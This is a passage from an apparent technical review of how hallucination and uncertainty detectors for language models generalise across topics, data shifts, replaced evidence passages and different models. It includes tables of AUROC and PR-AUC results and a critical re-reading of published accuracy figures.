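To see how large this effect is, suppose the head's scores for true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width. On the biographies, 29% of the claims were false, and a PR-AUC of 0.66 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81. If the AUROC stays at that level, the PR-AUC changes as follows:

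| Share of false claims (PR-AUC of guessing) | PR-AUC of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 29% | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 15% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.39 |
| 8% | 0.34 |

An uncertainty head that detected errors equally well on every topic could therefore have PR-AUCs from 0.34 to 0.56 if the share of false claims varied between 8% and 20%. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to that share, so 0.34 is more than four times the guessing level for a topic where 8% of the claims are false, but barely above it where 30% are. Each topic's PR-AUC should be compared with its own share of false claims, or with the PR-AUC of an untrained score on the same claims.

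Shelmanov and colleagues also report that their heads generalise to languages the heads were not trained on. The same caution applies, but here the bias may be in the opposite direction. A language model probably makes more mistakes in a language it was trained on less, and a higher share of errors raises the PR-AUC of every detector, including random guessing.

The evidence on probes is less encouraging. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) found that error detectors trained on a model's internal states fail to generalise across datasets, and concluded that models do not represent truthfulness in one universal way.

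One likely reason that a probe fails where a score combination succeeds is that the probe can learn to rely on a question's topic. A hidden state with 4,096 entries contains a lot of information about the topic. If a model gets most history questions in the training data wrong and most sports questions right, a probe can do well by recognising history, but it would then raise false alarms on a dataset where the history questions are easy. A score combination has fewer than 20 inputs, and each is supposed to rise with confidence whatever the topic, so it has much less opportunity to learn such shortcuts. The uncertainty head is somewhere in between, since it has many inputs but leaves out hidden states.

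The distance between the datasets may matter too. Chauhan and colleagues only moved combinations between datasets in the same domain. They did not train a combination on maths problems and then test it on factual questions, and they warn that the loss could be much larger in that case. They also used closed models, whose hidden states are not available to outsiders. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a probe and a score combination on the same answers from one open model, then testing both on the same series of datasets.

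### A type of question the model never trained on

The out-of-distribution test of Arteaga and colleagues used the same 5,000 unanswerable questions as their main faithfulness test. The difference was in the fine-tuning, which this time used 40,000 answerable questions and no others. The best classifier's accuracy fell sharply for every method:

| Method | Faithfulness test | Shift test |
|---|---|---|
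| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 62.4% |
| BatchEnsemble with noise | 96.5% | 61.9% |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| Sampling | 92.1% | 62.2% |

Arteaga and colleagues trained the classifiers on outputs from the shift test itself, so only the language model was tested on unfamiliar data. The test therefore measures how much information the uncertainty scores still contain, not how well a classifier trained on familiar questions would perform. Such a classifier would probably do worse, because the shift would affect it too.

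It is also unclear what the classifiers were predicting. According to the paper, the labels followed the same rule as in the faithfulness test. But models trained only on answerable questions reportedly hallucinated on every test point, so every label would be the same, and a classifier that always predicted that label would be 100% accurate.

As with the factual test, the published accuracies suggest how large the test set was. Several of them, such as 56.95% and 62.15%, are impossible with 1,000 test outputs, but all twenty fit a test set of 2,000, which would be a fifth of 10,000 outputs. Arteaga and colleagues used the same models to answer 5,000 answerable questions when they measured task accuracy. Perhaps they combined these with the unanswerable questions, and the classifiers had to tell the two apart. That would match their stated aim of testing whether the models recognise a shift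 in the data, but only their code or data could confirm this.

If the guess is right, half of the questions would be unanswerable, so giving every question the same label would be right 50% of the time and the best classifiers would beat that by 12 to 13 points. Under the bell-curve assumption, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. The classifiers would also have had to separate unsupported answers from mostly supported ones, a comparison missing from the main faithfulness test. For models that have never learned to abstain, 62% would then be a better estimate than 97.8% of how well these scores detect unsupported answers.

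Alternatively, the models may have abstained on some questions, in which case the accuracy of a constant guess is unknown and might be close to 62%. Either way, the signal appears weak. Logistic regression did best for every method and decision trees did worst, at 54.5% to 57.0%, as one would expect if flexible classifiers mostly fit noise. The ranking of the methods means little, because with 2,000 test outputs each accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 points.

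A weak signal makes sense for models trained only on answerable questions. In the earlier example of Park Skaryszewski, most of the uncertainty seemed to be about whether to abstain, not about which park to name. These models have learned that the passage always contains the answer, so much of this uncertainty might disappear. If so, adding unanswerable questions to the training data would help more than a better ensemble.

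### Replaced evidence

A prompt whose parts no longer match is a different kind of change. Besides the passages in CoQA and TriviaQA, Manchingal and colleagues replaced the supporting facts in OpenBookQA. ARC-Challenge supplies no evidence, so there they replaced the question and kept the four options. The table shows how well each score separated altered from intact prompts with Gemma-2-9B:

| Score | CoQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
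|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.739 | 0.538 | 0.472 |
| Base model, semantic entropy | 0.698 | 0.629 | 0.502 |
| One adapter, Kronecker-factored posterior | 0.827 | 0.642 | 0.512 |
| Five adapters, predictive entropy | 0.830 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.854 | 0.767 | 0.702 |
| Five adapters, credal bound | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.783 |

On CoQA, one adapter with a Laplace posterior provided almost all of the ensemble's gain in entropy over the base model. On the two multiple-choice datasets, it trailed the ensemble by 0.124 and 0.230. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, and they are the clearest evidence in the study for training several adapters, since the single adapter had done about as well as five on ordinary wrong answers. However, the posterior used one of the two smallest adapters, and a larger one might have come closer to the ensemble.

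Mutual information was slightly ahead of the ensemble's predictive entropy on replaced CoQA passages, although it had been clearly behind on ordinary wrong answers. The two were tied on OpenBookQA, while entropy was better on ARC-Challenge. So disagreement isn't always the better signal for altered prompts, but it is at least competitive. An example with two adapters and two possible answers shows why this might happen:

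| Prompt | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, matching passage | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Hard question, matching passage | 60/40 | 60/40 | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Replaced passage | 90/10 | 10/90 | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |

Entropy flags the hard question and mutual information does not. The flag is useful for finding wrong answers to ordinary questions, but it is a false alarm when the aim is to find replaced passages.

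The example assumes that adapters disagree more when the passage is wrong. This is plausible because all five learned to give the right answer when the passage matched the question, but nothing in their training determined what to do when it didn't. With a mismatched passage, each adapter's behaviour depends more on its own rank, learning rate and set of weight matrices.

The credal rule, which answers only if one answer's lowest probability across the adapters exceeds every rival's highest, also answered far fewer questions when the passages were replaced. On CoQA, it answered 31% to 48% of the questions with intact passages, depending on the model, and 4% to 8% with replaced ones. On TriviaQA with replaced passages, it answered at most 1%. Disagreement between the adapters is one reason. Another is that when the passage is wrong, the adapters spread their probability over many answers that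 the search never generates, and the rule counts this unexplored probability in favour of every rival.

An ordinary threshold also worked fairly well. Manchingal and colleagues chose a threshold for each score so that the same share of intact prompts would be answered as under the credal rule, then applied those thresholds to the altered prompts. Up to 8% of the altered prompts were still answered with the threshold on the ensemble's entropy, and up to 16% with the threshold on the base model's entropy. The credal rule led to fewer answers than the ensemble's entropy on Gemma and Llama, but not on Qwen. Semantic entropy was zero for most prompts, so no threshold on it could match the credal rule's share.

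The drop was much smaller on OpenBookQA, where the credal rule answered 65–71% of the questions, down from 87–92%. Its answers remained accurate, presumably because the models can answer many elementary science questions without the supporting fact. A detector of faithfulness errors should still flag these answers if the instructions require the model to use only the supplied fact.

The ranking of the scores also varies by model. On Llama, the credal bound was the best detector of replaced CoQA passages, with an AUROC of 0.867. On TriviaQA it came fourth, with 0.844, behind semantic entropy from the base model and both Laplace posteriors. On Qwen, the credal bound came second on both datasets, behind the ensemble's predictive entropy on CoQA and its mutual information on TriviaQA.

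Zhou and colleagues showed that a false but relevant passage tends to lower uncertainty. A system that reliably detects when a search has returned the wrong document may therefore still miss a relevant document that contains false facts.

Prompts unlike the fine-tuning data don't always raise uncertainty either. Manchingal and colleagues tested their adapters, which were fine-tuned on CoQA's questions about passages, on 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary instructions. With Gemma, the credal rule settled on one answer for 97.2% of the harmful requests and 38.4% of the ordinary instructions. The base model's average entropy was 0.02 for the harmful requests and 0.69 for the ordinary instructions. The answers to the harmful requests were refusals, which earlier safety training had made almost automatic.

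### Another model

There is little direct evidence on what happens to a detector when someone replaces the language model. Chauhan and colleagues did not train a score combination on one model and apply it to another, but their results for single scores suggest that some combinations would transfer badly. The table shows AUROCs on SimpleQA:

| Model | Wrong answers | Probability of the whole answer | Semantic entropy |
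|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46% | 0.54 | 0.83 |

A classifier trained on GPT-4o could learn to give a lot of weight to the probability of the whole answer, which is almost useless for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Semantic entropy, here computed from the sampled texts alone, varies much less between the models. Combinations of only text-based scores were nearly as good as full combinations in the tests without transfer, and they seem safer for a system whose model may change. Their thresholds would still need adjusting, because the error rates range from 46% to 92%.

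Probes and uncertainty heads depend more closely on one model. They take their inputs from particular layers and attention heads of that model, so a model with a different architecture generally needs a new detector. If the same model is fine-tuned further, the old detector still runs, but its inputs may have changed. Even an untrained score can change a lot, as in Hu and colleagues' income-inequality example. If labels cost as little as they did for Shelmanov and colleagues, retraining a head after each change of model would often be affordable.
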